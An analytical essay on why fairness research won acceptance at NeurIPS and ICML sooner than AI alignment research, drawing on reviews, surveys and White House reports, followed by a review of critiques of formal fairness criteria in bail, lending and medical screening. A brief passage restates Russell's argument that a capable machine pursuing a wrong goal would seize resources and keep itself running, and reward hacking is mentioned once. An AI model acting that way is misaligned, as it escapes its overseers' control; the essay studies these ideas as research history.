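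*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS, 2017) brings the number of known alignment papers in the main tracks of NIPS and ICML to eight. It is about how to train several learners, such as self-driving cars, so that human interruptions don't change what they learn. Part of the solution is to discard a learner's experience from moments when someone interrupted another learner. One reviewer called the problem important and wanted to see the paper at NIPS. Another noted that the theory covered only simple learners and would have liked a synthetic experiment.

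A year later, reviewers disagreed about *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS, 2018). One complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans, and expected little impact because it offered few solutions. A second praised its quality and significance. The third saw "a novel and important insight in value alignment", but said that one of its theorems repeated a result from 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann had listed the paper under two keywords, reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions), neither of which refers to safety.

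### Four points of comparison

| | Fairness: 12 papers, 45 reviews | Alignment: 7 papers, 22 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem's importance granted? | In 16 reviews, covering 10 papers | In 3 reviews, covering 3 papers |
| Is the social motive mentioned? | Usually, but rarely for bandits | By at least one reviewer for 4 papers |
| What evidence do reviewers want? | Comparisons with other fairness methods, tests of causal assumptions, practical applications | Real data, human participants, more realistic tasks |
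| What do they forgive? | Modest technique, missing experiments | Artificial tests, missing experiments, little theory in experimental papers |

The first row covers only reviewers who called the problem or topic itself important, or said something equivalent. They wrote 36% of the fairness reviews and 14% of the alignment reviews. Some cases were close. Counting "highly relevant" and "real-world relevance" in the reviews of "Inverse Reward Design" would raise the alignment share to 23%. Several reviews are of the same paper, so they aren't independent, and the difference between the two fields is only suggestive.

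The second row partly reflects the difference in subject matter. A reviewer can hardly describe equalized odds without mentioning groups of people, but can explain how a robot learns from comparisons without mentioning safety. Reviewers could thus easily assess alignment papers as ordinary reinforcement learning. Alignment papers could get into the main track this way, so their acceptance is weak evidence that reviewers recognised alignment as a topic.

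Reviewers did not clearly demand more evidence from alignment papers than from fairness papers. NIPS accepted purely theoretical work on both subjects, and some reviewers in each sample complained about the lack of experiments. The reasons for leniency differed more. Several fairness reviewers said outright that a useful concept made up for limited technique, while alignment reviewers more often cited sound theory, good experiments or clear writing. One reviewer of the Atari paper, for example, raised the score partly because of the paper's scholarship.

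After 2018, reviewers were still lenient towards fairness papers with good ideas. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 agreed to accept a fairness paper although they found its technical contribution and experiments lacking. One said the paper had already changed how they thought about parts of the subject.

### The missing rejections

All these papers were accepted, so their reviews show only part of how reviewers judged each subject. Reviewers may have rejected other alignment papers as too speculative, or other fairness papers as too far from machine learning, but NIPS did not publish the reviews of rejected papers. A proper comparison would need those reviews for both subjects.

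One fairness paper offers a partial view of rejection. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley wrote *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (NeurIPS, 2018) about methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in decisions. They argued that such methods can harm some members of the group they should help, and that separate thresholds for each group work better. One of the authors posted the paper's reviews from three conferences, including the two that had rejected it before NeurIPS accepted it:

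| Conference | Reviewers' verdicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| FAT\* 2018 | Two weak rejects, one accept | Reject |
| KDD 2018 | −2, −2 and −4 | Reject |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 6, 4 and 7 | Accept |

The first rejection came from the fairness researchers' own conference, which accepted 17 of 72 full submissions. One reviewer there liked the paper's message but objected that its theory ignored how hard it is to estimate the best thresholds from real data. At KDD, the harshest reviewer called fairness a very important and timely topic with high potential social value, but recommended rejection, citing misleading claims, flawed experiments and "pretentious" language.

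At NeurIPS, the reviewer who gave a 4 found the results underwhelming because they followed almost directly from earlier work. The reviewer who gave a 7 had raised the score after the authors' reply, and wrote that the submission did not "fit the mold of a traditional NIPS paper" but made an important contribution because the methods it criticised had become standard. Because the reviewers disagreed so much, the area chair read the whole paper. The area chair recommended acceptance and considered the simple proofs an advantage because they would help people understand the argument.

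The authors revised the paper between submissions, so the three decisions do not show that NeurIPS had lower standards. There seems to be no similar public record for an alignment paper from these years.

The twelve fairness papers in the sample were also not selected at random. Some reviewers revised their reviews after reading the authors' replies, so their first impressions may be lost. None of the reviews comes from ICML, so they do not show why its committee gave two awards to fairness papers in 2018.

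## Why did fairness become an accepted topic sooner than alignment?

Fairness became an accepted topic sooner mainly because its questions could be posed as problems that machine learning researchers already knew how to define and evaluate, and because more people were writing papers about it. Official concern about discrimination also helped, because it prompted the first workshop. Famous authors explain little of the difference, since alignment had them too. Doubts about superintelligence may have held alignment back, but the surviving evidence is not enough to distinguish their effect from that of a shortage of alignment papers.

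Alignment papers did get through review, so the puzzle is mostly about recognition of the topic. By the end of 2018 NeurIPS listed fairness as a subject area and ICML had given it two awards, while alignment had neither. Seven explanations are plausible, and each leads to a prediction:

| Explanation | What one would expect if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Fit with existing problems | Papers in a standard mathematical form get in, and papers without one go elsewhere |
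| Ready datasets and baselines | Fairness papers appear once suitable data exist |
| Documented harm, with law, press and government behind it | Topics without known victims take longer |
| Respected authors | Alignment papers have less distinguished authors |
| Workshops | Main-track papers follow workshops, often by the same people |
| Alignment's link to superintelligence | Researchers dismiss the problem, and reviewers object to it |
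| Supply | Authors submit few alignment papers, and reviewers accept them at the usual rate |

### A familiar problem with one more condition

A typical fairness paper takes ordinary classification and adds a limit on the gap between two groups' approval or error rates. Anyone with labelled data can measure both the overall error and that gap, so a reviewer can see whether a new method beats an old one.

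In alignment, the quantity to maximise is unknown, but researchers need it to measure success. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using games and simulated robots with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and then used to score the result. Their experiments resembled others in reinforcement learning, but most did not test the case that motivates the research, where nobody can write down the goal.

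Alignment papers in a standard form therefore got in, as this explanation predicts. It also predicts that the main tracks would refuse fairness work without a theorem or a new model. "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The paper became one of the best-known fairness studies of 2018, and it appeared at the first FAT\* conference. Buolamwini and Gebru may never have considered NIPS or ICML, so this example doesn't show that a main track would have refused it.

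Engineers often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The main-track fairness papers avoided it by reducing fairness to an equation. They could then evidently be quite critical of standard practice, including the usual objective, as long as the criticism came with a model and proofs. For example, "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" examined whether fairness criteria help anyone at all, and it shared the top award.

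### What influential papers valued

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the values expressed in 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded a value whenever a sentence presented some property of the research as desirable. They added new values to their list as they found them, ending with 59.

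| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues also graded how each paper justified its project. They found that 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 4% gave a rigorous argument linking the research to one. They also found that 98 of the 100 papers made no reference to possible negative effects. Such coding involves judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall.

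A fairness paper could offer most of what the table lists, including numbers, earlier methods to improve on and a new algorithm. Performance was the difficult item, because a fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy somewhat. This may be why so many of the papers stressed how small the loss was.

The study is of limited use for comparing fairness with alignment because, judging by their titles, none of its 100 papers was about either topic. Those papers were also heavily cited, and may differ from the larger number that reviewers accepted. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that reviewers at these conferences generally rewarded social importance. If reviewers of fairness papers did so, as several of their reviews suggest, they were making an exception.

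### Data that had been available for years

The availability of standard datasets doesn't explain well why fairness papers began to increase. The Adult dataset had been free to download since 1996, and data-mining researchers were already testing for discrimination on the German Credit dataset in 2008, yet NIPS accepted at most four fairness papers in 2016. Those papers also didn't depend on the standard datasets. Joseph and colleagues mainly proved theorems, Hardt and colleagues used credit scores, and Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word vectors trained on news articles.

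Alignment researchers also had test beds. The alignment papers of 2017 and 2018 used Atari games and simulated robots, both standard in reinforcement learning. But researchers lacked shared tasks on which a misaligned system would visibly fail until "AI Safety Gridworlds" supplied some at the end of 2017, after that year's papers had gone through review.

Data probably helped fairness research more after the topic had started to grow than before. ProPublica released the COMPAS data in 2016, and researchers soon used it widely. A newcomer could download the table of defendants and compare a few existing methods on it within days. By 2018 reviewers expected such comparisons, which made the topic look established and gave authors a clear way to show progress.

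### Discrimination had a government behind it

In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of how large-scale data collection was changing life and government. The press reported the review's conclusions about discrimination before they were published, for instance in PBS's *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans* (2014). The Executive Office of the President published the full findings on 1 May as *Big Data* (2014).

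Podesta's group warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it. One of its examples was Street Bump, an app Boston had developed to find potholes from the motion of drivers' phones. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so repairs would have gone mostly to richer neighbourhoods. The developers noticed this and first gave the app to city inspectors, who drove all over the city. Another example was E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the United States. A 2009 evaluation found that the database at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens. The group also feared a digital version of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. It asked for more research on measuring the harm that scores and algorithms do.

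In 2014, the harm from *learned* decision rules was still largely a forecast, much as the harm in alignment research was. Street Bump's developers had fixed its problem before launch, E-Verify's errors came from matching records, and redlining was done by people. New (2016), in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, went too far in calling the concerns of 2014 almost entirely hypothetical, since the E-Verify errors were real. Unlike alignment researchers, though, fairness researchers could point to decades of well-known discrimination by banks and employers, and to laws against it, so they only had to argue that a computer might continue it.

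A second White House report followed in May 2016. According to Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination*, it presented case studies on lending, employment, higher education and criminal justice, and its stated purpose was to prompt research and action rather than offer remedies. In lending, for example, phone bills and social connections might help someone without a credit history get a score, but might also link that person to others whom lenders seldom served. Nextgov's *White House* (2016) quotes the report's call for a principle of "equal opportunity by design".

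In the workshop description on the NeurIPS website, Hardt and Barocas quoted the request for technical expertise in Washington's 2014 report, then wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." Alignment researchers had nothing comparable to quote. In October 2016 a White House committee mentioned science fiction in discussing fears of superintelligent machines, and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage. The committee was judging policy, not research, but a reviewer who read its conclusion would hardly have thought the problem urgent.

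Press coverage came too late to explain the earliest papers. Joseph and colleagues posted their preprint in the same month that ProPublica published "Machine Bias", so they can't have written it in response. ProPublica's findings better explain the growth in fairness research in 2017 and 2018, when researchers could also use the impossibility proofs to explain the dispute over them.

Privacy and adversarial examples help test how much official concern and known victims mattered. Privacy was a central subject of the 2014 review, and the president's science advisers wrote a companion report on it. Yet in 2018 and 2019, main-track papers with "privacy" in the title were still fewer than those on fairness or bias. The title search misses many privacy papers, so this is only weak evidence that government attention was not enough by itself.

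Adversarial examples are stronger evidence. By 2018 few people, if any, had suffered because someone altered an image to fool a classifier, and no civil rights law covered this kind of attack. Yet ICML accepted at least eight papers on the subject that year, and one of them shared the best-paper award. Birhane and colleagues' sample includes 53 papers from 2018 and 2019, and a dozen of these deal with robustness, mostly against such attacks. The researchers rated the award winner as naming a societal need without justifying its connection to that need. A topic could rise quickly without documented harm if researchers could measure success on familiar data, which again suggests that fit with existing research practice mattered.

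### Famous authors and regular workshops

Reputation may have helped both topics, but it can't explain why fairness was accepted sooner, because alignment also had well-known researchers and institutions behind it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, was also a co-author of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Christiano and Leike's team included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The team worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, both of which Birhane and colleagues class as big technology companies. By their count, the share of highly cited papers with an author from such a company rose from 13% in 2008 and 2009 to 47% in 2018 and 2019.

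The two fields differed more in their workshops. The fairness workshop kept its name and met every year from 2014, so a student could present there one year and organise or review the next. The alignment meetings at NIPS had a different title each year, and the one in 2016 covered the reliability of machine learning in general. In both fields, people moved between workshops and the main track. Nobody has published a list of who reviewed which papers, so the claim that workshops trained fairness reviewers remains a guess.

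The fairness workshop also led to a conference, and alignment still has no equivalent. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) easily collected AI ethics research by taking all 1,775 papers from two conferences founded in 2018, FAccT (then called FAT\*) and AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, the broader field that includes alignment, so they had to assemble 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

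A field did not need its own conference to get papers into the general ones. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted the relevant ones by their vocabulary. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, which included robustness and security as well as alignment, 2,959 purely on ethics, and 609 on both. The twelve included the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, so safety papers may well have outnumbered ethics papers at the general conferences.

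The same data help explain why the acceptance of fairness did not lead to the acceptance of alignment. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and a few authors accounted for most of the contact between the two fields. The fields were less separate than that figure suggests, because half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. The data also begin after 2018, so the fields may have been less separate in 2016–2018.

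### Important, but not now

Public argument about superintelligence peaked just as the first alignment papers appeared. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make increasingly capable AI robust and beneficial. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, signed it. That same year, Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on a distant planet. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who gave the invited talk on bias at NIPS 2017, argued in *The New York Times* that worry about an existential threat distracted people from the harm existing systems were doing.

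Researchers also disputed what their colleagues believed. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* on a poll of fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that a distant danger could still be real.

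A survey from that summer gives a better idea of what authors at the two conferences thought. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Some of them read a short argument by Russell, which is reprinted in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Russell argues that the danger comes from very good decisions made for the wrong goal, not from "spooky emergent consciousness". The goal we give a machine may not match human values, and a capable machine will try to acquire resources and keep itself running to achieve it. If the goal leaves out something we care about, the machine may push that thing to an extreme, as when a robot rewarded only for speed might break furniture in its way.

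Respondents then answered separate questions about how important this problem was and how valuable it was to work on it at the time:

| Importance of the problem | Share | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
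| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, which AI Impacts rounds to two thirds, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Difficulty was probably not the main reason, as only a third considered it harder than most. Timing is a more likely reason. The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, so respondents may have thought that work on the problem could wait.

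Low priority was a milder obstacle than contempt. Only one respondent in nine denied that the problem was real. Of the 74 respondents who said what people misunderstood about AI, 11 mentioned the idea of machines controlling or fighting us and seven mentioned the influence of fiction. But low priority could still hurt a paper, because NIPS reviewers in 2016 scored every submission for potential impact. A reviewer who expected the work to be of no use for decades might reasonably have given it a 2.

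The survey's respondents had spent fewer years in the field than a sample of those who didn't reply (8.6 on average against 11.1) and had fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528). They may resemble the volunteer reviewers, mostly PhD students, more than the senior area chairs who made the decisions. Supporters of safety research helped pay for the survey, though the invitation did not reveal its subject. Grace and colleagues asked no matching question about fairness, so the survey doesn't show whether the same people would have called discrimination more urgent.

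Reviews of the accepted alignment papers show little hostility. Only one of 22 reviews complained, mildly, about "strong AI". Authors may have avoided more complaints by choosing technical titles and keywords. The techniques carried no stigma. Ng and Russell, who disagreed about superintelligence, had co-written one of the founding papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which ICML published in 2000. An alignment paper on that method could appeal to readers who agreed with either of them. But alignment papers presented as reinforcement learning research did little to make alignment visible as a topic.

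### Were there enough alignment papers to accept?

No one has counted submissions by topic, but we can estimate them roughly from acceptance rates. In 2017 and 2018 combined, NIPS accepted at least six alignment papers and 26 papers with "fairness" or "bias" in the title. If both kinds were accepted at the same rate as other papers, researchers submitted about 29 on alignment and 125 on fairness.

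Those numbers are believable for a field as small as alignment was, so equal treatment could have produced a gap of roughly the observed size. Unequal treatment could have done the same, since six acceptances could also have come from 58 submissions accepted at half the usual rate. The organisers could not easily have checked which occurred, because their list of subject areas had no entry for alignment.

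Some alignment researchers weren't trying to publish at conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from laboratories' websites to their collection because new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Their collection runs to July 2025, but alignment researchers were already releasing preprints and research agendas between 2016 and 2018. A group that wanted to reach a few dozen like-minded people quickly had little reason to wait six months for a decision. Others may not have submitted because they expected rejection, so stigma itself could have caused a shortage of submissions.

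Fairness research also started earlier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when companies and governments were putting AI systems into use. That is about right for the two fields' institutions, but technical work on discrimination had begun in data mining by 2008. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk, and credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning them into a technical programme in 2016. That paper named five problems, including reward hacking and how to supervise a system when checking all of its work is impractical.

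From those dates, it took ten years for a fairness paper to win a best-paper award at ICML and eight years for an alignment paper. The starting points are debatable, and the alignment award came after language models had made the subject much more pressing. Still, the comparison suggests that alignment may have been accepted later because it was a younger technical field, not because it was unusually unwelcome.

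### Explanations that remain tangled

The explanation with the widest support is that fairness fit better with the research the conferences already accepted. Fit also accounts for the alignment papers that got in and for the quick success of adversarial examples. The small number of people working on alignment is also hard to dismiss as an explanation. A topic could succeed without documented harm, but the White House report did prompt the fairness workshop.

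The other causes overlap too much to separate. The 2014 workshop brought future authors together, and its organizers cited the government's concern and asked for formal definitions in the workshop description. Any of these could have mattered most, and there was no other year in which fairness had one without the others.

It is just as hard to tell whether few alignment papers appeared because few were submitted or because reviewers had low regard for long-term questions. The reviews of rejected papers would help, if NIPS released them and someone identified those on alignment. Organisers could learn more from an experiment like the 2017 test of hidden author names. They could give reviewers two versions of one reinforcement-learning paper, one with an introduction about future AI and the other with an introduction about household robots, and compare the scores. However, this would measure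 the attitudes of today's reviewers, which have probably changed a good deal since 2016.

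## What did critics say about formal fairness definitions once they had succeeded?

Critics of formal fairness definitions mainly objected that a model can meet a criterion and still be part of an unjust system, and that forcing error rates to be equal can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Defenders conceded much of this but still valued formal work for measuring unfairness and for proving what no algorithm can achieve.

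### Five traps in a bail decision

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention until trial. Many judges see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) used this decision to describe five mistakes, which it called traps. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, had helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formal test in 2015. The paper criticized the field's general method but called most of the field's individual papers excellent on their own terms.

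The traps come from *abstraction*, the programmer's habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues instead wanted researchers to take a *sociotechnical* view, which treats a model and the people, institutions and laws around it as one system.

Designers fall into the *framing trap* when they check only the software's output, even though a judge makes the decision. Suppose a score flags 20 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups, so its false positive rates are equal. If the judge releases ten of those 20 in one group and two in the other, the court detains 10% of harmless defendants in the first group and 18% in the second. Equal false positive rates in the score don't prevent this gap, so the designer has to study how judges respond to scores.

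The *portability trap* is moving a method from one setting to another as if the setting didn't matter. Selbst and colleagues called the reductions paper from ICML 2018 a "stand-out example of abstract and portable design", because its method can make almost any classifier meet a fairness criterion. But every such method rests on assumptions, such as that the recorded data are close to the truth, or that the groups are equally able on the whole. An assumption that holds for hiring may fail for bail, and even two courts can differ too much to share a tool. Selbst and colleagues recommended that researchers state what their code is for and where it should not be used.

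Researchers fall into the *formalism trap* when they treat an equation as the whole meaning of fairness. Much of the law concerns how someone reached a decision. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but the same firing for another reason may be legal. Similarly, a bail score can have equal error rates and still leave defendants no way to correct a false entry in their record. A court could address this by using an understandable model and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge the result. The right criterion also depends on the setting, because wrongly shortlisting a job applicant wastes one of an employer's interviews, while a false positive in a bail decision keeps someone in jail.

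Software can also change how people behave, which Selbst and colleagues called the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or ignore it because they resent a private company's influence. Defendants may lie when a questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested. In sentencing, a risk score measures only how dangerous a person is, so judges may give less weight to rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment. A pilot study could reveal some of these effects before a court adopts the tool.

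The *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer must be software. A court that wants to detain fewer people could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default, without scoring them. Selbst and colleagues advised designers to consider first whether they need software at all, then work through the other traps in reverse order.

Selbst and colleagues accepted that nobody can model a whole court system and that trying to would give up the benefits of abstraction. They asked designers to include at least one human or institutional element. They also acknowledged that judges without scores are open to bias, so a flawed tool might still be better than none. Some formal work, such as the models of lending and policing that include feedback, had already gone beyond a single decision. Researchers can use those models to study some ripple effects mathematically, but only the ones they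 think to include.

### What a comparison between groups leaves out

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) objected that statistical criteria only compare groups with each other. A bail score that misjudges 40% of harmless defendants and 40% of dangerous ones in every group satisfies equalized odds, but all defendants have reason to complain. In the COMPAS dispute, researchers focused on the gap between Black and white defendants and tended to neglect the high error rates for both groups. The criteria also don't address whether the decision serves a just purpose.

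Green and Hu also thought the field had misread its own impossibility theorems. The theorems show that certain statistical measures conflict, which is a much narrower result than proving fairness impossible. People who hear "impossible" may conclude that every choice is equally defensible. Green and Hu concluded instead that there are no easy answers and that the public should help decide.

Their deeper objection is that segregation, police brutality and neglected public services contributed to the higher reoffending rate recorded among Black defendants. A court that detains people on the basis of an accurate, calibrated score therefore punishes them partly for what others did to their communities. Detention can also make later crime more likely. And if a reform cut reoffending in a district from 50% to 30%, a model trained on old records would keep predicting about 50% until someone retrained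 it.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argued for moving from formal to "substantive" fairness, since algorithms that meet mathematical standards of fairness can still worsen oppression. In bail decisions, for example, if courts gave defendants at high risk of missing a hearing a reminder and a free ride instead of jailing them, a difference in false positive rates would do far less harm, and the conflict between fairness criteria would matter less.

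In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) traced similar problems to American antidiscrimination law. Courts had looked for a blameworthy person and treated the surrounding social conditions as beyond their reach. Hoffmann argued that fairness researchers had looked instead for bad data or a bad algorithm.

Courts had also considered one trait at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because judges based their idea of race discrimination on the experience of Black men and their idea of sex discrimination on that of white women. Kearns and colleagues' subgroup method checks combinations of traits, which Hoffmann considered an improvement. But it still takes the categories as given and doesn't address how institutions create a hierarchy among them. Hoffmann's third complaint was that researchers concentrated on rights, opportunities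 and wealth. A better distribution of loans doesn't address insults to people's dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for searches about Black girls.

Hoffmann also objected to the 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper because equal error rates can have unequal consequences. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 30 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in each group. If members of the richer group have the time and money to get 15 of these refusals reversed, and members of the poorer group get only three reversed, 15% of creditworthy applicants in the richer group and 27% in the poorer group end up without a loan. The bank could measure errors after appeals, which would reveal the gap but not remove its cause.

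*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) criticised how fairness methods treat race as a protected attribute. They treat it as a fixed property of a person, like height, when it is a product of institutions and relationships. This can make the structural causes of unfairness look smaller than they are. However, a bank that stopped recording race could no longer detect gaps between racial groups, so the argument supports using the categories more carefully rather than dropping them.

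These objections are strongest against anyone who certifies a system as fair because it passes a statistical test. They are less help to a bank deciding on its next thousand applicants, because they provide no way to measure whether a change is an improvement. Hoffmann didn't claim otherwise, and presented the limits as a starting point for further work.

### When equal error rates are the wrong target

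Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, raised a statistical objection that applies even when the data are accurate and the purpose is good. An invented example from medicine shows the problem. Suppose that treating a disease early is worth five times the cost of a blood test. Testing then benefits anyone whose risk is above 20%. A doctor can distinguish two levels of risk, 40% and 10%, and tests everyone at the higher level. Each group has 100 people:

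| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 40% risk (tested) | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 10% risk (not tested) | 50 | 80 |
| Healthy people tested | 30 | 12 |
| All healthy people | 75 | 84 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |

A false positive here is a healthy person who takes the test. The doctor treats people with the same risk alike, and each decision is the best one for that patient given what the doctor knows. The false positive rates differ only because more people in group a are at high risk.

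To raise group b's rate to 40%, the doctor would have to test 24 of its low-risk members. These tests would find 2.4 cases on average, enough to justify only 12 tests. To lower group a's rate to 14%, the doctor would have to turn away 32 of its 50 high-risk members and miss about 13 cases. Either change would harm one group without helping the other.

Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a decision rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they depend heavily on how risk is distributed in each group.

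In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) showed the same effect with health survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian and 1% for white Americans would bring both screening rates to 75%. But some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans would get one that isn't worthwhile. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

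Critics had a similar objection to leaving out the protected attribute. At the same age and body mass index, Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients. A model that ignores race therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients, so a nominal risk threshold of 1.5% is in effect 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

Hardt and colleagues had argued that requiring equal error rates encourages a bank to collect better data on the group it predicts worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested a version of this idea on the Broward County data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Their model of that risk ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. It scored a defendant who was rearrested above one who wasn't 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants.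 The higher false positive rate for Black defendants therefore didn't come from poorer information about them.

The two researchers then deliberately made the scores less precise by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rates became equal when the ranking was right only 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A designer could equalize those rates by making predictions worse. The test covered only false positives, and equalized odds also compares true positive rates, so the test doesn't rule out every form of the incentive.

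The objection has limits, most of which Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged. It depends on good risk estimates, which biased labels can spoil. It is most convincing when the harms and benefits of a decision fall on the person concerned or their community, as with a medical test. It is less convincing for lending, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

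The two lines of criticism also conflict. Corbett-Davies and Goel agreed that past discrimination helps explain differences in reoffending, but they saw no reason to call an algorithm unfair for estimating present risk accurately. Green and Hu thought acting on such an estimate could continue the injustice. More data would not settle this disagreement, which is about what courts owe to people whose risk partly results from how society has treated them.

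### What defenders kept

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accepted many of the critiques and described four uses for computational work that don't require it to solve social problems by itself. Solon Barocas had co-organised the first fairness workshop, and Jon Kleinberg, another of the authors, had helped prove one of the impossibility theorems. Papers and reports from the period illustrate each use:

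- As a *diagnostic*, computing measures a problem precisely, as "Gender Shades" did for commercial face analysis.
- As a *formaliser*, it makes people state what they mean. A bank that writes down its definition of a qualified applicant gives others something definite to dispute.
- As a *rebuttal*, it shows what technology cannot do, as the impossibility theorems did for risk scores.
- As a *synecdoche*, in which a part stands for the whole, it draws attention to an old problem through a new example. ProPublica's report on COMPAS led many people to think about race and criminal justice more generally.

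A fairness criterion can be a bad constraint and still help find problems with a predictor. In the blood-test example, the doctor tests 80% of the sick people in group a but only 50% of those in group b. Raising group b's rate to 80% would mean testing 48 more low-risk people. But the gap shows that half of group b's cases are among people who appear low-risk, which is a good reason to look for a better predictor.

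Moritz Hardt, who helped found the formal approach, incorporated much of the criticism into *Fairness and Machine Learning: Limitations and Opportunities*, a textbook he wrote with Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. The chapter on when automated decisions are legitimate comes before the one on statistical criteria, and later chapters cover discrimination law and the wider social causes of inequality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose 2018 version of their paper Hardt had commented on, cited a 2019 version of the textbook as a sign that researchers increasingly recognised the shortcomings of formal definitions.

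### Where the critiques appeared

Most of these critiques appeared outside the main tracks. Selbst and colleagues published at FAT\*, Hoffmann in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, and Green and Hu at a workshop on debates in machine learning at ICML 2018. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave a tutorial at the same conference and published the long version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Some of these authors may never have wanted a place in a main track, so this doesn't show that reviewers rejected their work.

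Selbst and colleagues criticised most of the features that made fairness papers easy to accept. Reviewers favour a general definition, a method that works with any classifier and a comparison on standard data, but all three leave out the court or bank where someone will use the method. Selbst and colleagues also suspected that researchers might put their own need to publish innovative algorithms ahead of the needs of the people those algorithms affect.

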